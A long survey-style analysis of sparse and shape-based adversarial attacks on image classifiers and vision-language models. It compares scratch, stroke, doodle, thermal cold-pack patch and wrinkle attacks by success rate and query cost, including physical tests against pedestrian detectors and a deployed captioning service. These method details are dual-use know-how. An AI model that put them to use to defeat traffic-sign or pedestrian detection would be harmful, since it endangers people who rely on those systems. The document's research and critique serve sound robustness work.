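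*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) treats the last of these, BruSLeAttack, as the state of the art among sparse attacks that use scores. BruSLeAttack takes its replacement colours from a ready-made image, so the attacker mainly has to choose which pixels to replace. This narrows the search, as scratches do, but doesn't require the pixels to lie on a curve.

Sparse-RS also remains in use. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) includes it as a competing attack. For every attack, the paper checks that each success still produces a wrong class in a fresh run of the network, keeps the number of changed pixels within the budget, and uses only legal values. The scratch experiments would be easier to compare with newer ones if they had all gone through a common check like this.

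Many published comparisons give the attacks different tasks, as Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) complained in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* after reviewing the literature and its software. *RLGPA* (2026), which presents a sparse attack that uses only labels, does not compare its query counts with those of Sparse-RS or BruSLeAttack because those attacks use scores, which give an attacker more information per query.

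The newer results suggest that tests on old networks understate how many queries attacks need. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that BruSLeAttack needed an average of 391 queries against VGG-19, a convolutional network, and 1,509 against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while transformers divide it into blocks and relate the blocks to one another. GreedyPixel's own attack went from 477 queries to 1,620. Both attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time on both networks, but they needed three to four times as many queries against the transformer.

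Square Attack may offer a closer parallel to scratches, although it makes faint changes across the whole image. It starts with random vertical stripes one pixel wide, which convolutional networks are especially vulnerable to. In experiments by Lapid and colleagues with a limit of 24/255 per colour value, it needed a median of five queries against ResNet-50. Their own attack, which starts with similar stripes, needed a median of one.

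Square Attack's initial stripes are less effective against transformers. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports a median of 31 queries for Square Attack on Inception-v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16, although the mean was slightly lower on ViT-B/16, at 204 against 221, because the most difficult images took fewer queries. Scratches also owe their low median of 27 queries to early tries that happen to work on a convolutional network, so that figure may well not hold for a transformer.

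The closest current test is in *STROKE*, which compares its angled strokes with Patch-RS and with IMPACT, an attack that uses several irregular patches at once. *STROKE* reports a favourable balance of success, queries and running time for the strokes, and treats attacks on freely scattered pixels as a separate category. Like the 2022 results, this supports thin marks over compact patches, but it leaves open whether thin marks can match scattered pixels. Nobody appears to have tested the Bézier scratches, patch attacks and any-pixel attacks together on a vision transformer with equal budgets.

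## Which restrictions save queries: number, shape, colour and search method

Giulivi and colleagues also compared versions of their scratch attack, changing one feature at a time. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged each result over five runs. The standard version in the table is the three-scratch attack from the previous section, and the last column again counts each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

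| Version of the attack | Numbers to choose | Success rate | Mean queries, successes | Median queries, successes | Mean queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27 | 97.9% | 302 | 27 | 506 |
| One curve | 9 | 89.6% | 509 | 54 | 1,496 |
| Two curves | 18 | 96.6% | 316 | 37 | 645 |
| Four curves | 36 | 97.9% | 281 | 24 | 485 |
| Five curves | 45 | 97.9% | 301 | 23 | 505 |
| Straight lines | 21 | 96.3% | 302 | 31 | 661 |
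| Third-order curves | 33 | 97.6% | 290 | 25 | 523 |
| Fourth-order curves | 39 | 97.3% | 265 | 28 | 528 |
| One shared colour | 21 | 97.6% | 252 | 24 | 486 |
| Greys only | 21 | 92.4% | 534 | 94 | 1,253 |
| Colours from the image | – | 87.7% | 757 | 128 | 1,894 |

(The 21 for greys assumes one brightness value per scratch. The length for colours from the image depends on how the search refers to the image's pixels.)

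The number of queries doesn't rise with the length of the parameter vector, so a short vector isn't enough to save queries. The attack with one curve has the shortest vector but needs three times as many queries per image as the attack with five curves. Three versions of the attack have vectors of 21 numbers each, yet they need anywhere from 486 to 1,253 queries.

### The number of curves

Giulivi and colleagues divided a total budget of about 400 pixels equally among the curves, so each of five curves could cover about 80. The success rate rose as they added curves, up to three, and then stayed at 97.9%, while the median number of queries kept falling slightly. They think the median fell because the first few tries are more likely to work with more curves. They also argue that more parameters make the search harder, because the mean rose from 281 queries with four curves to 301 with five.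 This evidence is weak because the standard deviations between runs were 18 and 11 queries.

The experiment was meant to isolate the number of curves, but attacks with more curves also changed more pixels. A single curve covered only 187 pixels on average, less than half of the 400 allowed, because few smooth curves in a 224 by 224 image are nearly that long. Five curves covered 373. Going from one curve to two increased the number of changed pixels by half and brought 7.0 of the 8.3 percentage points gained in success.

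In 2020, Jere and colleagues offered a different explanation for a similar trend: scratches in several parts of an image can interfere with more of the shapes that the network uses. Separating this effect from that of area would require comparing one long curve with several short ones that cover the same total number of pixels. The count of filter windows from the previous section gives a rough estimate of the result. A horizontal scratch of 187 pixels overlaps about 1,350 windows. Cutting it into five pieces raises this to about 1,520, whereas five scratches totalling 373 pixels overlap about 2,820. By this measure, most of the benefit comes from the extra pixels, although the count doesn't take into account whether the windows lie on the main object.

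Attacks with three, four and five curves each failed on 2.1% of the images, perhaps largely the same ones. The any-pixel attack failed on only 0.1%, so a change of this size can fool the classifier on most of the images where the curves failed.

### Straight lines, curves and other shapes

A Bézier curve of order n has n + 1 control points, so order 1 is a straight line and order 2 is a quadratic curve. Higher orders can bend several times or cross themselves. With three scratches and the same pixel limit, the success rates for orders 1 to 4 were all between 96.3% and 97.9%. Quadratic curves succeeded on about 16 more images per 1,000 than straight lines, and higher orders brought no clear further benefit.

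The difference between lines and curves was much larger in 2020, when three legal curves fooled ResNet-50 on 73% of ImageNet images and three legal lines on 42%. The test used 100 images, so a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Jere and colleagues suspected that curves disrupt the network more than lines because it relies more on shape than on colour. If that were the main reason, lines should also have done much worse than curves in 2022.

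Two differences between the experiments probably explain more. First, the 2020 curves covered 1.3% of the image and the lines only 0.9%, while the 2022 limit of 133 pixels per scratch reduced how much extra area curves could cover. Second, the 2022 attack used a better search method and a more direct objective, and when nearly every attack succeeds, no shape can do much better than another.

Area doesn't fully explain which scratches succeed, though. In network-domain attacks where Jere and colleagues fixed one scratch at a random position and searched only over its colours, curves succeeded 53.8% of the time and lines 44.0%, even though the successful lines covered slightly more pixels. Curvature may matter more when the search can't move the scratch to a better position.

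Extra bends can also make an attack less successful. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which uses Bézier curves to shape patches for infrared cameras, reports 62.42% success for second-order curves and 39% to 47% for orders 3 to 6. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) attributes the poor performance of earlier attacks with flexible outlines to inefficient black-box search, and uses gradients to adjust its own outlines. More freedom of shape is probably more useful to an attacker who can compute gradients.

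*STROKE* tests whether the marks need to be thin. Its standard mark is a filled rectangle of fixed size that can have any position, angle and colour. The table compares marks of about 36 pixels each, at a nominal limit of 2% of the image and 10,000 queries. Each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries here.

| Shape | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: mean queries | ViT-B/16: success | ViT-B/16: mean queries |
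|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 18 × 2 | 99.4% | 799 | 96.8% | 1,067 |
| Ellipse, 13.6 × 3.4 | 95.2% | 795 | 97.6% | 756 |
| Ellipse, 9.6 × 4.8 | 95.6% | 890 | 97.4% | 717 |
| Circle, 6.8 across | 96.8% | 742 | 96.6% | 744 |
| Square, 6 × 6 | 93.0% | 1,485 | 96.0% | 1,151 |

On ResNet-50, the square needed twice as many queries as the circle. The paper attributes the square's high query count to its short, thick form, but the circle is just as compact, so compactness can't be the reason. On the vision transformer, a newer kind of network, circles and ellipses needed about 30% fewer queries than thin rectangles, with about the same success rate. Thin rectangles had the highest success rate on ResNet-50 but no such advantage on the transformer.

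The program stops adding strokes when the average coverage over all the images reaches 2%, so some images may have more than 2% covered. The average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded with a few strokes. If four-fifths of the images finished with 0.5% covered, the rest could reach 8% before the average reached 2%, unless a separate cap on the number of strokes stopped them first. This makes the success rates hard to compare with those of attacks that have a strict limit on each image.

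That problem affects the comparison with *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a much freer attack that searches for the shape, location, number and content of several irregular patches together. In a rerun on ResNet-50 with the same hardware and the same way of counting queries, IMPACT succeeded on 95.8% of images with a mean of 839 queries, and the rectangles succeeded on 98.4% with a mean of 796. The freer shapes did not save queries here, and they took about a hundred times as long to compute, at 22.53 seconds per image compared with 0.22 for the rectangles.

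In targeted attacks with 10,000 queries at the 2% setting, IMPACT's published success rate on ResNet-50 is 57.8%, compared with 43.0% for the rectangles. On ViT-B/16, the rectangles have the higher rate, at 70.8% compared with 48.2% for IMPACT.

### Colour: fewer choices or more contrast?

Giving three scratches a shared colour made very little difference, although it cut the number of possible colour combinations from 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to eight. The mean fell from 302 queries to 252, but the attack failed on three more images per 1,000. With failures counted, the saving was only 20 queries per image, from 506 to 486.

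The choice of colours matters more than the number of parameters. Three grey scratches, each with its own brightness value, take 21 numbers to describe, the same as three scratches that share one saturated colour. But the median was 94 queries for the grey scratches and 24 for those with the shared colour.

Contrast is one likely reason. On a mid-grey pixel, with every component at 0.5, each of the eight saturated colours makes a change of L2 length √(3 × 0.5²) = 0.87, the largest that the legal range allows. A grey chosen uniformly at random between black and white makes a change half as large on average. The search could still choose black or white, but it has to find them among all the greys, and it can't use strong hues such as pure red. Testing a version with only black and white would show how much each of these two handicaps matters. Colours taken from the image did worst, presumably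 because such a scratch often resembles what it covers.

In *STROKE*, white strokes succeeded on 95.2% of images against ResNet-50 with a mean of 1,125 queries, while strokes in random colours succeeded on 98.4% with a mean of 796. The difference was similar for the vision transformer. This appears to contradict the 2022 result for a shared colour, but the 2022 search could choose that colour to suit each image. *STROKE* used white for every image, and a white stroke hardly changes a bright background. Most of the random colours were not saturated, so being able to try different colours helped more than always using an extreme one.

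### The search method

The largest differences that don't involve the number of pixels or their colours come from the search method. With the same three curves, the same colours and the same 27 numbers, the success rates were:

- 83.6% for random search, adapted from Sparse-RS;
- 90.5% for particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves through the search space, each pulled towards the best positions found so far;
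- 93.9% for differential evolution, with 20 candidates and a fresh start every 200 rounds;
- 97.9% for NGO.

Random search therefore failed on 16.4% of the images and NGO on 2.1%. Giulivi and colleagues suggest that all four methods work well because the search space has few dimensions. That may be partly true, but it can't explain why random search failed about eight times as often as NGO in the same space. They report only success rates for this comparison, so it's unclear whether a better search method also lowers the median number of queries. The choice of method probably matters most on difficult images, where early tries rarely succeed by luck.

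Random search did worst with scratches, but it almost never failed in the any-pixel attack. This is probably because the any-pixel attack keeps most of its pixels at each step, and so most of its progress, while moving one control point can shift nearly all of a curve's pixels.

The ranking may partly reflect how well each method was set up. Giulivi and colleagues used Nevergrad's default versions of particle swarm and NGO, wrote their own random search, and modified differential evolution. Meta AI lists NGO as one of the two best methods on a varied set of test problems, so an attacker who used Nevergrad's defaults started with a strong method.

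A strong search method can still fail if the scratch is described in the wrong way. Jere and colleagues used CMA-ES to choose colours for scratches in a fixed position, with a function that mapped any number into the legal colour range, and succeeded only about 2% of the time. NGO may also have relied on CMA-ES at first, but it could move the curves.

### Many shapes, changed one at a time

Williams and Li (2022), in *Art-Attack*, cover a small image with overlapping transparent shapes, then clip the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than 0.05. Unlike scratches, the resulting marks are faint and can extend over the whole image. A circle takes seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. A rectangle takes eight numbers and a triangle takes ten.

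The search keeps a single set of shapes. At each step it picks one shape, changes some of the numbers that define it and keeps the new version if the classifier's scores improve for the attack. Occasionally it also changes which shapes lie on top. The longer it goes without an improvement, the more likely it is to replace the chosen numbers with random ones instead of shifting them.

Williams and Li attacked three networks using 100 CIFAR-10 images. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and allowed 10,000 queries per attempt. Five circles succeeded in 54% to 59% of attempts, depending on the network, and 100 circles in 94% to 99%. On one of the networks, increasing the number of circles from five to 100 also reduced the mean number of queries per successful attack from 1,142 to 893, although it raised the number of parameters from 35 to 700.

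Using 35 rectangles instead of five lowers the mean number of queries when each failed attack is counted as 10,000 queries. On the same network, the mean falls from about 2,510 to 1,570 because the success rate rises from 82.7% to 95.8%. It falls on the other two networks too. Among successful attacks alone, the mean rises from 944 to 1,199, which Williams and Li attribute to the larger search space.

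Williams and Li found that using many circles was most efficient, and suggest that networks are especially vulnerable to small local patches of noise. The comparison doesn't establish that circles are better than other shapes, because only circles had a size limit, a radius of about five pixels. Five circles of that size cover less than half of a 32 by 32 image. When each pixel may change by only 0.05, an attack needs to change many pixels, so five circles may have done poorly because they covered too little of the image.

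Williams and Li also compared their shape-based attack with two attacks that search a compressed 8 by 8 image, which has 192 numbers. At its best settings, their attack succeeded more often and used up to 50% fewer queries, even though it had to choose several times as many numbers.

*STROKE* likewise leaves most of the mark unchanged while it adjusts a small part. Covering 2% of an image takes at least 28 rectangles of 36 pixels, or 168 numbers for their positions, angles and colours. The search sets only the six numbers for one stroke at a time. It tries 25 random strokes, adds the best one and repeats. Once it has enough strokes, it removes one at a time and searches for a better replacement. On ResNet-50, this second stage raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at the 2% setting. Part of that gain comes from extra queries, because the version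 without replacement stops after placing its last stroke.

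## Hand-drawn copies, physical patches and deployed models

Anyone with a marker can draw a scratch on a traffic sign, but the scratch may not fool the classifier if it differs slightly from the curve the computer designed. The attack may also fail when a camera records the sign from changing distances and in changing light. The evidence that hand-drawn copies work comes mainly from 20 people using drawing programs, and the evidence about cameras comes from cold patches in thermal images.

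### Scratches confined to a traffic sign

Giulivi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise traffic signs from TSRD, a collection of 6,164 images in 58 classes. The model reached 98% accuracy on test images. They outlined the visible part of the sign by hand in more than 100 other images and let the attacks change only the pixels inside the outline. They also modified Patch-RS, the random-search patch attack, to keep its patch on the sign.

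Three curves of up to 133 pixels each fooled the classifier on every image, with a mean of 68 queries and a median of 6. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels succeeded on 97.5% of the images, with a mean of 366 queries and a median of 195.

The two success rates are too close to show which attack succeeds more often. On about 100 images, 97.5% means two or three failures, and an attack that fails on 3% of all signs would have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all 100. The difference in queries is much larger. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the patch needed an average of about 607 per image and the scratches needed 68.

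Both attacks did much better here than on ImageNet, where the patch succeeded 79.5% of the time and the scratches needed a median of 27 queries. The sign classifier was evidently easier to fool with any visible mark. By the calculation used earlier for ImageNet, a median of six queries implies that about 11% of random sets of three curves would succeed, compared with about 2.5% on ImageNet. A search can't improve much in six queries, so on a typical sign the attack was probably little better than drawing random curves in bright colours. If so, ordinary graffiti might also fool this classifier quite often.

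Each scratch was a digital edit to one photograph, not a mark on a real sign, so the search could fit it to that photograph's exact framing and lighting. A painted scratch has to work in many frames as a car approaches. Suppose a sign 60 cm wide fills 200 pixels, so that a line one pixel wide corresponds to a mark 3 mm wide. At twice the distance, the line covers only half a pixel, and the camera mixes the paint with the surface around it, turning a pure red line on a white sign pink. At half the original distance, the line is two pixels wide, which the search never tried. Real paint also seldom produces colour values of exactly 0 or 255.

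Several scratches are harder to paint than one because their relative positions matter. Giulivi and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and never use more than five.

### Copying a doodle by hand

Nara and Matsui tested how well attacks work after people copy them by hand. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, on Caltech-101, a photograph collection with 101 classes. For each network, they chose 400 photographs that it classified correctly and used its gradients to design black curves 1.5 pixels wide. They split the successful doodles among 20 people aged 32 to 68, who copied them freehand onto the photographs using their own devices, most often with Microsoft Paint.

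| Network | Curves | Fooled by the computer's doodle | Fooled by the hand-drawn copy | Copies that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 of 400 | 52 | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 of 400 | 208 | 84% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 of 400 | 35 | 66% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 of 400 | 131 | 77% |

About four in five hand-drawn copies fooled the classifier, but people copied only doodles that had already succeeded. Across all 400 photographs, three hand-drawn curves fooled ResNet-50 on 52% and ViT-B/32 on 33%. There is no comparison with three black curves that the same people drew wherever they liked. Some of those would have worked too, so it is hard to say how much the computer's design contributed.

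The copies worked as often as they did partly because the search had tested each doodle under ten random distortions at a time. These were small affine transformations, which combine shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting. Attacks on physical objects commonly use this general technique, called expectation over transformation. When Nara and Matsui left the transformations out, clearly fewer copies worked, while the computer's own success rate hardly changed.

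The program saved a doodle only if it fooled the network under ten fresh transformations, yet a fifth of the hand-drawn copies failed. One reason may be that an affine transformation moves all the curves together, whereas a person's hand makes individual lines wobble. Another may be that some doodles passed the test by luck. A doodle that works under 80% of transformations has an 11% chance of passing ten in a row, and the program ran this test up to 10,000 times per attempt as it adjusted the curves. It also kept the smallest doodle that passed, which would tend to select designs that only just fooled the network.

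Nara and Matsui examined failed copies with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's decision. In many of them, the highlighted area was far from where it had been with the computer's version. When both versions worked, it stayed in roughly the same place. In one successful example, the doodle covered the part of a crab that ResNet-50 had relied on. The network then relied on one of the legs and classified the image as "ant". This explanation is plausible for that one picture, but Grad-CAM can't establish that the leg caused the error.

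ViT-B/32 resisted the doodles somewhat better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network type. Nara and Matsui retrained every layer of the transformer but only the last layer of ResNet-50, the two networks had different kinds of pretraining, and the 400 photographs were different.

An attacker drawing on a real object may not have the target network's weights and may have to design the doodle on another network. Doodles transferred poorly between networks. With random transformations, 24% of the three-curve copies that fooled ResNet-50 also fooled ViT-B/32, and 20% transferred in the other direction. For single curves, the rates were 27% and 17%. Leaving out the transformations lowered all four rates, one of them to zero. If 24% of the 208 successful copies for ResNet-50 transferred, they would fool ViT-B/32 on about 50 of 400 photographs, or one in eight, compared with a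 third for three curves designed for ViT-B/32 and copied by hand.

Some doodles suggested rules that a person could apply without copying anything. Three small circles on a helicopter made ResNet-50 label it "airplane", and one line on a wrench made it label the wrench "umbrella". Nara and Matsui drew similar marks on other helicopters and wrenches, and the network misclassified those too. They show selected examples and give no success rate, so it's unclear how general the rules are.

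All the drawing took place on screens. The curves were always perfectly black, the photograph never changed, and no camera had to capture the result. The random transformations covered errors in placing the curves, but not glare, blur or a new viewpoint. Nara and Matsui suggest drawing on real objects with pens and spray cans as future work.

A black-box attacker could also use random transformations, but would need more queries. Testing each candidate under ten transformations takes ten queries instead of one, and fewer scratches work under all ten than in a single test. The median of six queries on traffic signs is therefore not an estimate of how many queries a durable scratch would need.

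### Curved patches for thermal cameras

Physical tests of Bézier shapes exist for infrared cameras, which record heat. A warm pedestrian appears bright, and a cold pack on the body appears as a dark shape. The attacker can choose the shape but has almost no choice of colour.

*Thermal Topology Collapse* attacks networks that find pedestrians in thermal images. The patch is a six-by-six grid of cells, and its width is a quarter of the pedestrian's height. Each cell is either present or absent, and each of its sides is a quadratic Bézier curve with fixed ends. The middle control point can move only at right angles to the side, by at most 0.45 of the cell's width, so neighbouring curves can't cross. If every side bends independently, the design has 36 on-off choices and 84 bends, or 120 numbers.

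That is several times as many numbers as three scratches need, but a single design has to work on every pedestrian. The search used particle swarm optimisation with 50 candidates and ten rounds, which makes 550 designs including the starting candidates. It pasted each design onto all the pedestrians in the dataset and randomly shifted, rescaled and warped the images, with the warping meant to imitate folds in clothing. With 100 images and one distortion per image, this would take 55,000 queries, though the attacker would need to run the search only once.

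In the physical test, a person wore cold packs at about 24 °C inside a transparent raincoat. The attack counted as successful if it lowered the confidence of YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector, below 0.5 for a pedestrian the model would otherwise have detected.

| Distance from camera | Images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m | 23 | 100% |
| 5.6 m | 31 | 100% |
| 6.0 m | 37 | 100% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.77% |
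| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.55% |
| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.10% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.29% |

The reported overall success rate was 92.59%, but weighting the rates in the table by the number of images gives about 95%. Success fell with distance as the pedestrian took up fewer pixels and the shape of the patch blurred.

Oddly, the attack did better in physical tests than in digital ones. Digital patches hid only 62.42% of the pedestrians in the main dataset from the same detector. Making and photographing the patch is very unlikely to have improved it, so the physical scenes were probably easier, with short distances and little variety. Pictures of one person in one place also provide much less evidence than the same number of pictures of different people.

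The physical test had no control in which a person wore cold packs in an arbitrary arrangement. Digital tests suggest that such an arrangement might also work well. In those tests, patches with straight sides succeeded 52.23% of the time, and curved patches found by random search succeeded 55.41% of the time. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from putting a cold object of this size on a warm body, and the curves and the better search together add perhaps ten percentage points.

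The comparison in which higher-order curves did worse was also digital. *Thermal Topology Collapse* attributes their lower success to unstable bends that break up the cold region. But every second-order curve can be written as a third-order one, so if the limits on the control points allow it, a good enough search would do at least as well with the higher order. With only 550 candidates, the search probably missed more successful designs that were available to it.

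The type of network made a larger difference than the type of curve. On the main dataset, patches designed separately for each detector succeeded 89.91% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, and 20.20% of the time against DETR, a transformer-based one.

### Curved lines against infrared vision-language models

An overlapping team used marks that look more like scratches. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which can label a picture, describe it or answer questions about it. Their patch is a network of curved lines on a five-by-five grid of cells. Of the 85 numbers that define the patch, 25 switch cells on or off and 60 bend the edges. Neighbouring cells share an edge, so the lines join up.

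The patch's width is a quarter of the target's height, and each line's thickness is a fifth of a cell's width. For a person 1.7 m tall, the patch is about 42 cm wide and its lines are 1.7 cm thick. If the person fills 200 of the 288 rows in the camera's image, each line is two pixels thick, close to the one-pixel scratches in ordinary photographs.

This attacker needs more access than a scratch attacker. The search uses the features that the model computes from an image, a long list of numbers representing its content, which most commercial services don't return. It doesn't use gradients or weights. Hu and colleagues first recorded the features of ordinary infrared pictures of people, calculated their average μ, and found the main directions U in which they vary. For a patched image with features z′, the search tried to increase

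‖(I − UUᵀ)(z′ − μ)‖².

The matrix I − UUᵀ removes the part of the change along the usual directions, so a change in pose, for example, might count for little, while a change unlike any among the ordinary pictures counts fully. Other terms in the objective rewarded patches that altered which images the model treated as similar, and penalised strong contrast, rough edges and large areas. The search used a form of differential evolution that adjusts its own settings, with 50 candidates over 100 generations.

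The main test used 300 infrared images of people, synthesised from ordinary photographs, and four CLIP models adapted to infrared. A CLIP model compares an image with written labels, here for 80 categories, and picks the best match. The attack succeeded if the model picked any label other than "person".

| Model | Curved-line patch | Best earlier infrared patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.33% | 22.67% |
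| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.67% | 34.00% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 48.00% | 27.67% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.33% | 20.67% |

The patch also affected models that write text, including versions of LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo. GPT-5 scored their output from 0 to 100, and the patch lowered accuracy scores for captions by 15 to 20 points and scores for answers to questions by 16 to 23. These models use image encoders from CLIP models that Hu and colleagues had already attacked, so the results show that the patch can disrupt generated text as well as labels. They are weaker evidence about systems with other image encoders.

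In the physical test, a person wore cold patches under an outer garment, which hid them from view but not from the thermal camera. The attack, which was not redesigned for the camera, succeeded on 70.76% of video frames indoors, at 6.2 to 11.0 m, and on 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 m. The model was apparently OpenAI CLIP, the default in these experiments, which would make the physical success rate a little over 20 percentage points lower than the digital one.

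Each scene comes from a video of 80 to 90 seconds sampled three times a second, or at most about 270 frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the effective sample is far smaller. Hu and colleagues also don't report how often the model failed to recognise the same person without the patch. This matters especially outdoors, where the attack succeeded slightly more often despite the greater distance. They suggest that the busier background made the person less distinct to the model. If so, the model might have made more mistakes there even without the patch.

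In their digital tests of other designs, restricting the search to patterns with a compact description clearly helped. Choosing the patch's pixels individually reduced success against OpenAI CLIP from 94.33% to 30.33%, although free pixels can imitate almost any pattern of lines. In the ImageNet experiments, by contrast, freely placed pixels had beaten curves.

Replacing the curves with straight segments reduced success to 7.00%, and Hu and colleagues conclude that connected curves are essential. Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with other evidence, since straight sides lowered success by about ten points in *Thermal Topology Collapse* and straight scratches lowered it by less than two on ImageNet. Even the older infrared patches, which included a regular grid, reached around 20% against the same model. The result may be due to something specific to this objective or this search, so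 it would be unwise to generalise from it.

Like the doodles, the patches did not transfer reliably to other models. The patch designed for OpenAI CLIP succeeded 51.15% of the time against Meta-CLIP but only about 14% of the time against each of the other two models. The paper's average of 43.49% for this patch includes OpenAI CLIP itself. Without it, the average is 26.54%.

Both infrared studies tested training on patched images as a defense. For the vision-language model, this cut the original patch's success rate to 15.33%, but a patch redesigned against the retrained model reached 78.00%. The retrained pedestrian detector resisted a redesigned patch better. On another dataset, training lowered the original patch's success rate from 86.21% to 28.16%, and a redesigned patch reached only 36.89%. An attacker would also have to make new cold packs after every model update, which a digital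 attacker wouldn't.

### Microsoft's captioning service

The tests on a deployed product were purely digital, although Jere and colleagues describe theirs under the heading "Physical Attack". In 2020 they sent scratched image files to a Microsoft service that returned a caption and a confidence value. With three scratches and at most 2,500 queries, they lowered the confidence from 0.87 to 0.25. The original caption was "a large passenger jet flying through a cloudy blue sky". The service captioned one scratched version "a group of people flying kites in the sky" and returned no caption for another.

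Giulivi and colleagues tried the service again on 6 September 2021, using three scratches of up to 500 pixels each on another picture of a plane. The caption changed markedly within six iterations. They didn't count earlier changes such as "a jet" for "a plane", so this count depends on their judgement of what makes a caption wrong. They attacked only one image because the service limited their query rate. Both teams reported the problem to Microsoft.

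A captioning service has no fixed list of classes, so the attackers couldn't use the margin loss. They minimised the caption's confidence instead, hoping that lower confidence would also lead to wrong captions. However, an application that ignored captions with a confidence below 0.5 would have rejected the caption at 0.25. A wrong caption with high confidence would be more dangerous, but the search didn't optimise for one.

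These tests show that scratches could fool a commercial system whose network the attackers knew nothing about, but they give very little evidence of how often. The published examples from 2020 all start from one photograph, and the 2021 test used one more. Even if the researchers had picked the 2021 image at random, a single success would be consistent with a success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A result from 2021 also can't show whether a captioning service is vulnerable in December 2026, after five years of changes to such models. A useful test today would need many images, a fixed rule for what counts as a wrong caption, and the same number of unoptimised scratches for comparison.

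### Wrinkles instead of lines

A short list of numbers can also describe changes that aren't drawn marks. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, distorted photographs as if someone had printed them on creased paper or cloth. Their program adds up ripples of three sizes to get the height z of an imaginary surface at every point. It then shifts the picture sideways in proportion to the slope:

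horizontal shift = γ × ∂z/∂u,

where u is the horizontal position and γ sets the strength. The vertical shift works the same way. Where the surface is level nothing moves, and on the side of a crease the picture is stretched or squeezed. Finally, the program adjusts the brightness to imitate shading. The attacker searches over the strength, number and frequency of the ripples and a few similar settings, while the program places the ripples at random.

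The search used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the better candidates, with 350 tries per image. The test used 300 photographs from 30 categories and the ordinary versions of the same four CLIP models.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | "Random" wrinkles | Optimised wrinkles |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 52% | 43% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 68% | 58% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 75% | 66% |
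| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 53% | 42% |

The optimised wrinkles reduced accuracy by 32 to 54 percentage points. Wrinkles labelled "random", a term the paper doesn't define, caused most of that drop too. If "random" means that the wrinkle settings were chosen at random, the search contributed only 9 to 11 points, and the models were mainly vulnerable to wrinkling in general. That would resemble the traffic-sign result, where nearly any scribble seemed to have a fair chance of working.

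Shading may account for part of the damage. Hu and colleagues call the brightness adjustment mild, but their settings multiply the brightness by a base of 0.4 to 0.8, plus at most 0.2 to 0.4 at the highest points of the surface. With mid-range settings, the picture keeps between 60% and 90% of its brightness. They tested the three ripple sizes separately, but they didn't test the warping without the shading.

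They then showed the distorted images to models that write text. The scores GPT-4 gave the models' captions fell by 17 to 40 points out of 100, and the share of questions the models answered correctly fell by 23 to 31 percentage points. As in the infrared study, each model used an image encoder that the wrinkles had been designed to fool, so this was transfer between tasks rather than between encoders.

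The wrinkles were also digital. Folding a real poster into a particular computed surface would be much harder than copying three curves, and the creases would change whenever someone touched it. A physical version would therefore need wrinkles that fool the classifier in many arrangements. The results for "random" wrinkles suggest that such wrinkles may be common, but confirming this would require photographs of real creased prints.

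## Detectability: what people, filters and query monitors can notice

People can usually see an adversarial scratch, so an attacker who hopes it will pass for graffiti needs it to look ordinary.

### Seeing a mark and recognising an attack

Jere and colleagues took the idea from scratches on old printed photographs, and wrote that their own scratches often look like natural artefacts. Neither they nor Giulivi and colleagues report asking viewers whether the marks looked suspicious. There is some reason to doubt that the marks look natural, because the 2022 attack can choose green, cyan or magenta, which are rarely the colours of accidental damage.

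Studies of faint noise mostly measure whether people can see it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to label 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". People identified 42% of the altered images when the attack could change each colour value by up to 16 of the 256 levels, and 27.4% when the limit was 8 levels. How well they did also depends on how often they labelled clean images "perturbed", since someone who gave that answer at random 42% of the time would also identify about 42% of the altered images.

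Some patches are far easier to spot than others. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with the clean originals. They identified the altered image 94.5% of the time for the MPGD attack, but only 4.2% of the time for the paper's own patches, which were designed to be inconspicuous. In such a test, people would presumably spot a saturated scratch about as often as the MPGD attack, but a passer-by has no clean original to compare with a scratched sign.

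*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most relevant evidence on whether visible marks look ordinary. In the study, 32 people rated pictures of traffic signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17, and signs with simulated cracks, dirt and fading averaged 3.66. Signs crossed by an adversarial laser beam averaged 2.17, and signs with adversarial shadows averaged 1.66.

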